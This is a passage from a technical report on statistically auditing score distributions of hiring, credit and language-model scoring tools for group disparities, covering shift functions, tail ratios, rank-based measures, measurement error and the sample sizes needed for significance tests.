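Becker and colleagues show direction by splitting each distance into the part that favours a group and the part that disadvantages it. In their tests on German credit data, the distance between men's and women's scores among borrowers who repaid was 0.083, and 99% of it was to women's disadvantage. After they removed sex from the model's inputs, the distance fell to 0.048, but 93% of it was in women's favour. A reader who saw only the two totals might conclude that women were still behind, by a smaller amount. The second distance is small enough to be chance, so the model may have become neutral.

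To see where the groups differ, an auditor can subtract one group's quantiles from the other's and plot the results. Statisticians call this the shift function. In the combined case, the difference at any quantile is

quantile of B − quantile of A = 0.2 + 0.095z,

where z is group A's score at that quantile. The constant is the difference in means, and 0.095 is the difference in standard deviations. These are the values for all three cases:

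| Quantile | Shift | Spread | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| 10% | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 99.9% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The three cases are now easy to tell apart. In the combined case, on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 10, group B is ahead by 0.8 points at the 10% quantile and by 4.2 points at the 99% quantile. It is behind only in the lowest 1.8% of ranks.

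The table also shows why the Wasserstein-1 distance is almost the same in the combined case as in the shift case. The distance is the average absolute value of the shift function. Giving group B a wider spread tilts the line, raising the top half and lowering the bottom half by the same amount, so the average height stays at 0.2. The distance is slightly larger, at 0.201, because the line dips below zero at the lowest quantiles and taking absolute values makes those negative values positive. More generally, if one group has the higher value at every quantile, the Wasserstein-1 distance equals the absolute difference in means.

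Developers who set a limit on this distance can therefore still leave a large gap in part of the distribution. Wang and colleagues worked out how to adjust two groups' predictions to keep the Wasserstein distance under a chosen limit with the smallest increase in squared error. With a limit on Wasserstein-1, the best adjustment removes small gaps entirely and subtracts the same amount from each large one. Suppose the groups differ by 1 point in the bottom third of ranks, 2 points in the middle third and 9 points in the top third, an average of 4. Under a limit of 2 points, the adjustment removes the gaps in the bottom and middle thirds but leaves a 6-point gap in the top third.

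Wang and colleagues also consider the Wasserstein-∞ distance, which is the largest gap at any rank. Limiting this distance to 2 points would change the gaps to 1, 2 and 2. The Wasserstein-∞ distance is the safer choice if the top scores decide who gets a job, although the largest gap in a small sample may come from a single person. The Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the square root of the average squared gap, falls between the Wasserstein-1 and Wasserstein-∞ distances. It is 0.200 in the shift case and 0.222 in the combined case.

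Rousselet gives two simulated examples, each with 300 people per group, in which a test on means finds a clear difference. In one, the groups differ by about 0.6 at all nine deciles (the 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% quantiles). In the other, the groups barely differ in the lower half, and the gap widens steadily towards the top. If these were scores from a hiring tool, the first pattern would affect applicants at every level, but the second would hardly matter to an employer who uses the scores only to screen out the weakest applicants.

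The R function that Rousselet uses to compute the shift function in these two examples works only with deciles, according to its source code in *shift function calc*, so it can't show a gap at the cutoff for a top-2% shortlist. A companion function, *shifthd_pbci*, accepts any quantiles and allows tied scores, which is useful when a language model gives half the applicants a 7 or an 8. Comparing many quantiles at once also makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance. Guttorp's *shiftplot* addresses this with 95% confidence bands that hold for the whole curve simultaneously, using a method that Doksum and Sievers published in 1976.

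A shift function measures gaps in score points, so it does not directly show how many people are affected. A 4-point lead at the 99% quantile might double a group's share of the shortlist or hardly change it, depending on how tightly the top scores cluster. An auditor who finds a gap there still needs to count the people above the cut-off.

### Distances that weight one tail

An auditor who needs a single number can also give one tail more weight. *Body and Tail* (2018), a study of financial risk, describes a family of measures with one setting for the lower tail and another for the upper. Setting both to 0 gives Cramér–von Mises, and setting both to 1 gives Anderson–Darling. The study raises one setting at a time, because it is hard to examine one tail alone with a measure that weights both. *A Unifying Framework for Some Directed Distances in Statistics* (2022) lists several one-tailed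 versions, including one that divides the squared gap by a chosen power of 1 − H, the share of people who score higher.

Applied to the worked cases, these upper-tail versions give:

| Squared gap divided by | Shift | Spread | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − H | 0.0095 | 0.0011 | 0.0127 |
| (1 − H)² | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.100 |

The first version is a third higher in the combined case than in the shift case, and the second is more than twice as high. The second works well because it divides the absolute difference in pass rates by the share of people above the cut-off, so it measures a relative difference, as a tail ratio does.

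The stronger weighting makes the result depend on the few people with the highest scores and gives almost no weight to the lower tail, where a group might be failing a minimum standard. The power is also as arbitrary a choice as a cut-off, and harder to explain to an employer or a court. A tail ratio is simpler when the cut-off is known. A tail-weighted distance makes more sense for comparing many models automatically when nobody yet knows how selective their users will be.

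*Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses the statistics of rare events to model the largest effects that changing a person's group has on a program's output. Earlier software tests measured the average effect. The newer method could find a hiring tool that scores most applicants about the same when their names are changed to suggest another group, but marks a few down severely. Comparing the two groups' score distributions might not reveal this.

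## Can a gap at the extremes come from the scale or from the model's accuracy?

Suppose a vendor reports a variance ratio of 1.2 for a model that scores résumés. The applicants in one group may actually vary more, but the ratio could also come from a scale that stretches differences at the top, a maximum score that many people reach, random error in the scoring, or a model that predicts one group's performance better than the other's. Only some of these causes change who gets an interview.

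### Stretching the scale

Take two normally distributed groups with a variance of 1, and let group B average 0.5 higher than group A. Now replace every score x with eˣ, where e is about 2.718. Nobody's rank changes, but differences between high scores grow and differences between low scores shrink. Group B has more high scorers, so its scores spread out more. The variance of eˣ for a normal x with mean μ and variance σ² is

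(e^(σ²) − 1) · e^(2μ + σ²).

When σ² is 1 in both groups, every factor in the variance ratio (VR) cancels except e^(2 × 0.5), so the VR rises from 1 to e. Replacing x with −e⁻ˣ also preserves ranks but stretches the bottom of the scale instead.

| Measure | Original scores | Top stretched | Bottom stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| VR (B/A) | 1.00 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| d, pooled | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
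| Chance that B outscores A | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Tail ratio above A's top 2% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

So an auditor could find that group B varies much more than group A, much less, or exactly as much, depending on the scale. The last two rows stay the same because they depend only on the order of the scores. Stretching the scores therefore cannot by itself produce a tail ratio above a percentile, provided that the auditor counts the people above that percentile. An auditor who put the stretched scores' means and variances into the normal formula would get a tail ratio of 8.6 instead of 3.0.

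This kind of stretching is common. Many credit models calculate a raw number and convert it to a probability of default. When defaults are rare, that conversion is close to exponentiation, so two auditors may report very different VRs for the same model if one uses the raw numbers and the other uses the probabilities.

Stretching the scale can change less when the groups have the same median. In the spread case, no rank-preserving change of scale can bring group B's variance below group A's, because B has more people far from the shared median on both sides. But such a change can still create a gap in means. Stretching the top of the scale moves d from 0 to 0.07, and stretching the bottom moves it to −0.07.

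### Gap measures that use only ranks

Education researchers have worked on this problem for years because different school tests have no common unit. Ho and Haertel (2006), in *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples*, call a measure "metric-free" if it stays the same under any change of scale that preserves rank. They used such measures to compare gaps between Hispanic and White students on four Californian testing programmes. Ho (2009) extended the approach in *A Nonparametric Framework for Comparing Trends and Gaps Across Tests*. An auditor comparing hiring tools from two vendors has the same problem, because a point on one tool's scale may not equal a point on the other's.

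How much does the choice of scale matter for real tests? According to Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, plausible changes of scale can move d by more than 0.10. They recommend a statistic called V:

V = √2 · Φ⁻¹(P),

where P is the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the standard normal CDF. V equals d when both groups are normal, even if their variances differ. In the example above it is 0.5 on all three scales.

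The variance ratio also has a rank-based version. At each of several cut-offs, an auditor takes the share of each group at or below it and converts that share to the point on the standard normal curve with the same share below it. In the combined case, cut-offs of 0, 1 and 2 give 0, 1 and 2 for group A and −0.18, 0.73 and 1.64 for group B, so B's values rise by 0.913 for every 1 that A's rise. The inverse of that slope is 1.095, the ratio of the standard deviations, and its square is the VR of 1.2. For the exponentiated groups, the slope is exactly 1, which shows that the VR of 2.72 came from the scale. *Practical Issues in Estimating Achievement Gaps from Coarsened Data* (Reardon and Ho, 2014) explains that the points fall on a straight line whenever some common change of scale would make both groups normal, and that the auditor does not need to know what that change is.

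Ranks don't always show which group is ahead overall. *Ordinal data* (2025), a statistician's blog post, points out that ranks are themselves numerical scores, so averaging them is one choice of scale among many. If one group is ahead at every cut-off, it is ahead on average on every scale. If the two CDFs cross, as they do in the spread case, which group is ahead overall depends on how much a gain at the top should count against a loss at the bottom. The post concludes that someone who takes ranks seriously must accept that many pairs of groups have no overall order. An auditor can still report which group is ahead at a particular cut-off.

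### Ceilings, floors and coarse grades

A maximum score reduces the spread of the higher-scoring group more. Suppose group A would average 85 and group B 90, both with a standard deviation of 10, on a scale that stops at 100. Everyone who would have scored more than 100 gets 100. The VR falls from 1 to 0.85, so group B seems less variable than group A. About 16% of B and 7% of A have the top score, a ratio of 2.4. Without the ceiling, the tail ratio above group A's top 1% would have been 3.4, but the capped scores don't distinguish those people from others who got 100. A minimum score raises the VR, because it reduces the spread of the lower-scoring group more.

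Coarse grades can distort the results more. Suppose a language model first forms the same fine-grained scores as the hiring tool in the first section, where both groups average 50 but group B varies more. If the model then reports these scores on a scale of 1 to 10, but gives everyone below 50 a 7 and everyone above 50 an 8, half of each group gets each grade. The VR and the tail ratio are both 1, and the reported grades no longer show the ten-to-one imbalance in the top 2%.

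The same grades can create a gap at the top. In the earlier example, where group B averages 0.2 lower than group A but has 1.2 times the variance, almost equal shares of the two groups score above 2. But if the model gives an 8 to everyone above 0, 50% of group A and 43% of group B get the top grade, a tail ratio of 0.86. An employer who wants to interview 2% of applicants must then choose among those with an 8. If the employer chooses at random, the shortlist will have the same ratio on average, so the rounding affects who gets interviewed.

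Ties also weaken rank-based measures, which usually count a tie as half a win for each group. With the two groups 0.5 standard deviations apart and a single boundary at group A's median, the estimated chance that B outscores A falls from 64% to 60%, and V falls from 0.50 to 0.34. The loss is much smaller with four grades. In Ho and Reardon's simulations, counting ties as half-wins understated large gaps by almost 10%, while methods that fitted a curve through the groups' shares at each boundary had almost no bias.

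Where the boundaries fall matters as much as how many there are. Reardon and Ho found that using four grades instead of full scores increased the standard error of V by only 3% to 7% when the boundaries were near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles. The increase was much larger when the boundaries were close together or all on one side of the median. If a model gives nearly everyone a 7 or an 8, there is only one useful boundary, which is not enough to tell a difference in means from a difference in spread.

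People may also interpret grades differently from the underlying scores. In a chapter of Dorans and Cook's *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement* (2016), Haertel and Ho argue that dividing a test's scale into levels such as "basic" and "proficient" produces a new score, which needs its own evidence of validity. In one of their examples, a test helps decide which pupils receive extra English teaching. The test may measure English well even if the cut-off selects the wrong pupils. Similarly, a vendor who labels everyone with an 8 or more a "strong match" needs evidence for that label as well as for the underlying score.

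### Does the group with the higher average vary more?

The meta-analysis of children's IQ tests by Giofrè and colleagues suggests that differences in means and variances often go together. They combined 75 studies with about 46,000 children and compared boys with girls on five broad abilities:

| Ability | d (boys minus girls) | VR (boys/girls) |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | −0.34 | 0.95 |
| Short-term memory | −0.02 | 1.01 |
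| Fluid reasoning | 0.08 | 1.03 |
| Verbal knowledge | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| Visual processing | 0.20 | 1.06 |

Across the abilities, the VR rose by about 2.4% for every 0.1 that d moved in boys' favour. At equal means, the fitted VR was 1.025. Giofrè and colleagues propose that a trait that is more developed in one sex takes more energy and time to develop, so illness, poor nutrition and other stresses disrupt it more and make it vary more in that sex. They describe the evidence for this as suggestive.

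A mildly stretched scale would produce the same pattern. Replacing x with e^(0.12x) is enough to produce the whole slope, and it would raise a normal distribution's skewness to only about 0.36. Reardon and Ho note that skewness on US state tests rarely exceeds 0.5 in either direction, so 0.36 would not be unusual. But publishers of IQ tests usually set their scales so that scores are close to normal, which makes this explanation less likely. Stretching also cannot explain why the fitted VR is above 1 when the means are equal. And two of the individual tests, general knowledge and assembling puzzles, had almost the same d (0.25 and 0.24) but VRs of 1.23 and 0.99, whereas a single stretch common to all the tests would have given them similar VRs.

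On the international reading tests, by contrast, the sex with the lower average had more variable scores, so a higher mean does not reliably indicate which group will vary more. If the group with the higher mean also varies more in an audit, the rank-based slope will show whether the scale is the reason.

### Random error in the scores

If random error adds the same variance to both groups, it moves the VR towards 1. With true variances of 1 and 1.2, an error variance of 0.5 gives observed variances of 1.5 and 1.7, and the VR falls from 1.2 to 1.13. With an error variance of 2, it falls to 1.07. The standardized mean difference (d) also shrinks, because error increases the standard deviation in its denominator without changing the average gap.

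Test developers describe error by its effect on reliability, which is the share of observed variance that reflects real differences between people. Multiplying each group's observed variance by its reliability recovers the true variance, so

true VR = observed VR × (reliability for B / reliability for A).

If the groups' reliabilities are equal, no correction is necessary. Reardon and Ho collected 1,438 reliability figures from tests in 38 US states and found averages of 0.895 for White students, 0.897 for Hispanic students and 0.899 for Black students. Differences that small would change a VR by less than 1%. An auditor cannot assume that a language model's scores are equally reliable for all groups, but can check by having the model score the same documents several times.

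Error can also be larger for one group. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models a recruiter who estimates each candidate's quality without bias but with more random error for one group, perhaps because the recruiter has met fewer candidates from that group. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 in both groups, and error adds 0.2 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The VR of the estimates is then 1.25, although the VR of true quality is 1. When the recruiter selects fewer than half of the candidates, group B is overrepresented because random error puts more of its members above the cut-off.

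Emelianov and colleagues prove that selecting both groups at equal rates would raise the average true quality of the people selected in this model. This holds only if the recruiter picks the people with the highest estimates. If a second round reveals true quality, equal rates in the first round can lower the quality of the final selection.

### Predictions that are less accurate for one group

A statistical prediction behaves differently from an unbiased estimate with error added. Least-squares regression, a standard way to fit a model, chooses the predictions with the smallest average squared error. The errors that remain are uncorrelated with the predictions, so

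variance of outcome = variance of prediction + variance of error.

R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for. The variance of the predictions is therefore R² times the variance of the outcome. If R² is 0.6 for group B and 0.5 for group A, and true performance has the same distribution in both groups, the predictions have variances in the ratio 0.6 to 0.5. The VR is 1.2, as in the spread case, with no difference between the people. (This requires the predictions to be the least-squares fit within each group, which one regression fitted to everybody does not guarantee.)

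When a model has little information about someone, its best prediction stays close to the average, so poorer information narrows a group's predictions. In Emelianov and colleagues' model, poorer information widened the estimates instead. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) models a decision-maker who knows how noisy each group's estimates are and ranks candidates by expected quality. Applying that method to the recruiter's estimates would shrink the noisier ones more and change the VR from 1.25 to 0.80, so the other group would look more variable.

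Automated essay scoring has long used regression. *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement* (Johnson and McCaffrey, 2023) describes a system from the 1960s that predicted human marks from 30 features, such as essay length and punctuation, and explained about 50% of their variation. By the identity above, its scores would have had about half the variance of the human marks. A language model that is simply asked for a grade does not minimize squared error against any outcome, so an auditor has to check whether its scores behave like shrunken predictions or noisy estimates.

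Johnson and McCaffrey call a scoring system biased if it gives one group lower or higher scores than its members' true performance would lead one to expect. By that standard, the less accurate predictions for group A in the example are unfair to its best people. Among people whose true performance is 2 standard deviations above average, the predictions average 1.0 in group A and 1.2 in group B. But among people with the same prediction, the two groups perform equally well on average, so an employer would see no bias in the scores.

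### Finding the cause

An auditor can first check the share of each group at the maximum and minimum scores and the number of grades the model actually uses. If many people are tied, the vendor may have finer scores. The rank-based slope then shows whether a difference in spread remains after a change of scale. If the slope is close to 1 but the ordinary VR is not, the scale is probably the cause, and the difference in spread will not affect an employer who selects by rank.

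Separating real differences from unequal accuracy takes information about outcomes, or careful human marks for a sample of applications. For least-squares predictions,

VR of predictions = VR of outcomes × (R² for B / R² for A).

If the human marks have a VR of 1.2 and R² is the same for both groups, the model has reproduced a difference already in the marks. If the human marks have a VR of 1 and the R² values are 0.6 and 0.5, unequal accuracy explains the whole gap. To detect noisy estimates, the auditor can compare high scorers' outcomes with their scores, after putting both on the same scale. If the scores are good predictions, people who score 2 points above average should perform about 2 points above average. In the recruiter example, they would perform only about 1.7 points above average in group A and 1.3 in group B. Human marks for a random sample of applicants are usually more useful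 for these checks than performance records, which cover only people the employer hired.

Unequal accuracy changes who gets selected even when it explains the whole gap. With 10,000 applicants in each group and R² values of 0.6 for group B and 0.5 for group A, the top 2% of predictions include about 245 people from group B and 155 from group A. Group A's impact ratio is 0.63, which fails the four-fifths rule, although both groups contain the same number of excellent candidates. Unlike in Emelianov and colleagues' model, selecting equal numbers from each group would slightly lower the shortlist's expected performance, because the predictions already rank people by expected performance. Better information about group A would let the employer find more of that group's strongest candidates without lowering expected performance.

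## How much data does each statistic need?

An audit uses a sample of applicants or documents, and a different sample would have given slightly different numbers. The standard error of a statistic is the standard deviation it would have across many such samples. As a rule, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The number of people needed to detect a gap depends heavily on the statistic. For example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs about 16 times as many people as a variance test to detect the spread case.

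### Standard errors

For the standardized mean difference (d), Nakagawa, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering an Accurate and Generalizable Simulation-Based Method to Obtain Bias-corrected Point Estimates*, give

variance of d = (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/[2(n₁ + n₂ − 2)],

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With n people in each group and a small d, the second term hardly matters and the standard error is about √(2/n). That is 0.1 with 200 people per group.

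The variance ratio (VR) is noisier. For normal data with true variance σ², the sample variance itself has a variance of 2σ⁴/(n − 1). Dividing by σ⁴ gives the approximate variance of its logarithm, 2/(n − 1), and the two groups' contributions add up, so

standard error of log VR ≈ √(4/n).

With 200 people per group and equal true variances, the sample VR will fall between 0.76 and 1.32 in 95% of audits. An auditor who takes formulas from another field should check whether they use variances or standard deviations. *One dataset, four meta-analyses* (Lacza, Mizuno and colleagues, 2026) uses "lnVR" for the log ratio of standard deviations, whose standard error is half that of the log variance ratio.

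Heavy tails make the VR even noisier. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme scores are more common. According to *A bootstrap test for equality of variances* (Cahoy, 2018), the log of a sample variance has a variance of roughly (kurtosis − 1)/n. If kurtosis rises from 3 to 6, the standard error of log VR rises from √(4/n) to √(10/n), so an auditor needs two and a half times as many people for the same precision.

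The standard error of a tail share p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the logarithm of a tail ratio, it is

√[(1 − p₁)/a + (1 − p₂)/b],

where a and b are the numbers of people beyond the cut-off. When the tails are small, this is close to √(1/a + 1/b), so the precision depends almost entirely on the smaller count. The hiring tool in the first section put 35 people from group A and 365 from group B above 71.5. The tail ratio is 10.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.4 to 14.7, even though the tool scored 20,000 people. With 1,000 applicants per group and counts of 4 and 37, the interval would run from 3.3 to 26.

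If nobody from group A is above the cut-off, the formula fails. Nakagawa and colleagues describe a common correction that adds 0.5 to that zero count and to the number of people in group A below the cut-off. With counts of 0 and 37, this gives a tail ratio of 74, but the interval runs from about 5 to 1,200, so the size of the ratio is still very uncertain.

### Sample sizes for the worked cases

These formulas show how many people each test needs before the true gap just reaches the 5% critical value. For the t-test, which compares two means, d must equal 1.96 × √(2/n), so in the shift case

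n = 2 × (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 190 per group.

In the spread case, a variance test needs a sample of about 460, which is 4 × (1.96/0.182)², where 0.182 is the log of 1.2. A test that counts people above a score of 2 needs about 1,700. The shares above that score are 2.28% and 3.39%, and the variance of their difference is 0.055/n, so the calculation is 0.055 × (1.96/0.0112)².

With n samples in each group, the critical value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is about 1.36 × √(2/n). The distances in the two cases are 0.080 and 0.022, so reaching the critical value takes about 580 and 7,600 samples per group, respectively. The Anderson–Darling test compares n/2 times the average described earlier with a critical value of about 2.49.

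| Test | Shift | Spread | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test of means | 190 | No gap to find | 210 |
| Variance test | No gap to find | 460 | 460 |
| Count above 2 | 1,300 | 1,700 | 360 |
| Anderson–Darling | 260 | 2,200 | 260 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 580 | 7,600 | 530 |

In the combined case, counting the tail takes fewer people than testing the variance, because both differences add to group B's share above 2.

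For the first three tests, a sample of this size gives only about a 50% chance of detecting the gap, because the gap in the sample will be smaller than the true one about half the time. A test's chance of detecting a real gap is called its power. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, which takes about twice as many people. The t-test then needs 390 people in the shift case. In the spread case, the variance test needs 940 and the tail count needs 3,400.

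The two distance tests have no equally simple formula for power, so an auditor would have to estimate it by simulation. At the sample sizes in the table, they detect the disparity somewhat more than half the time. In the spread case, for instance, the gap between the CDFs is largest at two points, one on each side of the mean. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect the disparity at either point, so it succeeds at least three times in four, but it still needs far more data than the variance test.

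Name-swap tests need much less data because the same document appears under both names. If r is the correlation between a document's two scores, Nakagawa and colleagues' formulas for paired data multiply the variance of the mean gap by 1 − r and, for normal scores, the variance of log VR by 1 − r². At r = 0.9, the shift case needs about 20 documents instead of 190 people per group, and the spread case needs about 90 instead of 460.

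### Why Kolmogorov–Smirnov is weak in the tails

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the same critical value at every score, although chance moves the CDFs more at some scores than at others. Where a share H of people score at or below some point, the standard error of the gap between the curves is √(H(1 − H)) × √(2/n). Dowd (2020) explains in *A new ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* that this error is largest at the median. A gap at the median is therefore significant once it reaches 2.7 standard errors, while a gap at the 98% quantile must reach 9.7. Anderson–Darling corrects for this by dividing by H(1 − H).

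Linden compared the Anderson–Darling and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests in simulations with two groups. In one set, the groups differed by up to five standard deviations, but only in narrow bands around the 5% and 95% quantiles. With 1,000 people in total, Anderson–Darling detected the difference 11% of the time and Kolmogorov–Smirnov 4.5%, which is no better than its false-positive rate. With 4,000 people, the rates were 91% and 14%. Kolmogorov–Smirnov did better when the differences lay around the 25% and 75% quantiles, detecting them 45% of the time with 1,000 people, compared with 19% for Anderson–Darling.

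Anderson–Darling can still miss a gap that matters. The faulty model described earlier gave everyone in group A a score below 90, while 100 of the 10,000 people in group B scored 95. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.010, below the critical value of 0.019 for groups of this size, and the Anderson–Darling statistic is 0.5, far below its critical value of 2.49. An auditor who relied on these two whole-distribution tests would therefore clear the model. Yet if the groups had equal chances of scoring above 90, the probability that all 100 people above 90 would come from group B is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

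Anderson–Darling is not the best choice for every difference either. With 50 people per group, Dowd found it nearly as powerful as the t-test for a shift in means. For a difference in variance, it was less powerful than the Wasserstein test, and the standard variance test was far more powerful than both. These contrasts are hidden when power is averaged over many kinds of difference. *Simulation Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (2024) compared single samples with a specified distribution. In one set of mixed cases, average power was 59% for Anderson–Darling, 57% for Wasserstein and 50% for Kolmogorov–Smirnov.

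### Testing variances when scores are not normal

The standard variance test, the F-test, compares the VR with the values that chance would produce if both groups were normal with equal variances. Few tests do better on normal data, but on other data the F-test uses the wrong standard error. Collecting more data does not help, because the right and wrong standard errors shrink at the same rate. When the variances are equal, the F-test should find a significant difference 5% of the time, but it finds one about 21% of the time if the kurtosis is 6 and about 33% if it is 9. For scores spread evenly across a range, which have a kurtosis of 1.8, the false-positive rate is only 0.2%, and the test will miss real differences.

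The statistician George Box pointed out this problem in 1953 for a related test. According to *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances* (Gastwirth, Gel and Miao, 2010), he remarked that the test was more useful for testing normality than for comparing variances. Real scores are often not normally distributed. Ruscio and Roche cite a 1989 study by Theodore Micceri of 440 large samples of achievement and psychological test scores, in which every sample failed at least one test of normality.

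Levene's test avoids the problem by comparing means instead of variances. It takes each person's absolute distance from their group's average and tests whether the mean distance differs between groups. Tests of means work well on non-normal data. The Brown–Forsythe version measures distances from the median, which works better for skewed distributions.

For the two ten-person groups in the first section, the mean distance from the median is 5.8 points in group A and 13.8 in group B. The Brown–Forsythe statistic is 4.8, just above the critical value of 4.4. The F-test's VR of 6.1 exceeds its critical value of 4.0 by a wider margin, but only because the test assumes normality. *Subgroup Inconsistency and the Dilution Effect in Levene's Test for Homoscedasticity* (2026) likewise describes the F-test as slightly more powerful for perfectly normal data and the Brown–Forsythe version as better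 at controlling false positives for other data.

Levene-type tests are too conservative in very small groups. In Cahoy's simulations with five people per group and one variance ten times the other, the median-based test detected the difference 8% of the time, averaged over six distributions. A bootstrap version detected it 25% of the time.

### Permutation and bootstrap methods

A permutation test replaces the theoretical critical value with one from the data. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the scores, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The p-value is

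(1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles).

Shuffling works for any statistic, including a tail ratio or a Wasserstein distance, and does not require normally distributed scores. However, it tests whether the two distributions are identical, so a difference in means can distort a test of variances. Subtracting each group's median first largely fixes this. In a name-swap test, the auditor should swap the two names' scores within each document instead of shuffling all the scores together.

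A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a gap. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from each group's data, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The standard deviation of the gap over many such samples estimates its standard error. The bootstrap cannot supply cases that the original sample lacks, so if nobody from group A scored above the cut-off in that sample, nobody from group A will in any bootstrap sample.

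Nakagawa and colleagues describe a version that needs only published summaries. It draws thousands of plausible means and variances from their sampling distributions and computes the statistic of interest from each set. An auditor could use it to put an interval around a tail ratio modelled from a vendor's means and standard deviations, but the interval would not account for any non-normality in the scores.

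### Trivial gaps in huge samples

A d of 0.01, which is a tenth of a point on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, becomes significant with about 77,000 people per group. Linden notes that statisticians have long criticized using significance tests to judge whether groups are comparable, because the results depend on sample size.

The remedy is to compare a confidence interval with the smallest gap that would matter. With 100,000 people per group and an estimated d of 0.01, the interval runs from 0.001 to 0.019. The gap is probably real but well below 0.1, the strictest threshold mentioned earlier. A small Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance needs more care, because a distance of 0.01 could come from a d of 0.025, which hardly anyone would notice, or from the faulty model that excludes group A from the top scores.

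Thresholds from other fields may not suit an audit. Some researchers treat a VR above 2 as a problem, but *Beyond the Mean* (Linden, 2026) traces this rule to simulations of when regression adjustment fails in treatment comparisons. Even a VR of 1.2 can matter to an employer that shortlists few candidates.

Auditors of language models can easily produce large samples by running the same documents many times. Scoring 100 résumés 50 times each yields 5,000 scores, but they describe only 100 résumés. Repeated runs reduce the noise in each résumé's score and provide a baseline for that noise, but they do not show how the model would treat other résumés. A permutation test or bootstrap should therefore keep all the scores for one résumé together.

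### Many groups and many cut-offs

An auditor who makes three independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 14% chance of at least one false positive. Eight race-and-gender groups form 28 pairs, and 28 independent comparisons would have a 76% chance. (Pairs that share a group are not independent, so the true figure is lower.)

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 28 pairs, a p-value must be below 0.0018 to count as significant, and the t-test needs about 790 people per group for 80% power in the shift case instead of 390. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the gaps it flags. It suits a first screening of many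 groups, when the auditor will follow up each flagged gap with new data.

An auditor can also run a single test of whether all the groups have the same distribution. *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests* (Linden, 2026) repeated the tail simulation with three groups, two of them identical. With 4,000 people, Anderson–Darling's power fell from 91% to 62%. The critical value rises with the number of groups even when the added groups do not differ, so an auditor who suspects that a model disadvantages a particular group should compare that group directly.

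Reporting only the largest VR among many pairs is also risky, because the largest of many noisy ratios tends to be high by chance. Among the psychology studies that Ruscio and Roche collected, 44% of those with more than four groups had a ratio above 3, about three times the share among those with two groups. *Beyond the Mean* proposes a weighted combination of all the log VRs, which performed better than the largest ratio when a small sample was split among many groups.

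Searching for a cut-off creates the same problem. An auditor who tries 50 cut-offs and reports the worst tail ratio cannot use the ordinary 1.96 rule. A permutation test can account for the search if the auditor repeats the search in every shuffle and records the worst ratio each time. The auditor can instead choose one or two cut-offs before seeing the scores, which reduces power less.

### Tied scores

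Published critical values for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assume that no two people have the same score. Suppose a language model gives half the applicants a 7 and the other half an 8. The test then compares only the share of each group that got an 8. With n people in each group, the published table requires a gap of 1.36 × √(2/n) for significance at the 5% level, while an ordinary test of two proportions requires 0.98 × √(2/n), so someone using the table needs almost twice as many people to detect the same gap. A permutation test corrects this because every shuffle contains the same ties.

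Ties can cause the opposite problem for Anderson–Darling. The statistic counts the gap at a score once for every person who has that score, so one large block of ties can produce a significant result on its own, as Linden warns. The auditor should check what share of each group falls in that block before concluding that the distributions differ at other scores too.

### Small intersectional groups

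Groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as older Black women, are often small. Enlarging the comparison group helps only a little, because the small group contributes most of the standard error. These are the smallest gaps that a comparison with 1,000 other people would detect with 80% power, if scores are normal:

| People in the small group | d | VR, if the small group varies more |
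|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.52 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 0.18 | 1.3 |

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) examines how small a group can be before even an extreme disparity is inconclusive. A simple version of the calculation treats the overall pass rate as known. If half of all applicants pass, the probability that nobody in a group of five passes by chance is 3%, so five people are enough for a significant result in a one-sided test. If only 10% pass, the group needs 29 people. For a top-2% shortlist it needs 149, so a tool could exclude every member of a smaller group without producing a significant result.

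*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) points out that an audit's output looks the same whether there is no disparity or the group is too small to reveal one. In its tests on synthetic medical data, the size of a gap correlated only moderately with how often the gap was statistically significant (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the audit could detect raised the correlation to 0.78. Auditors should report this smallest detectable gap beside every non-significant result.

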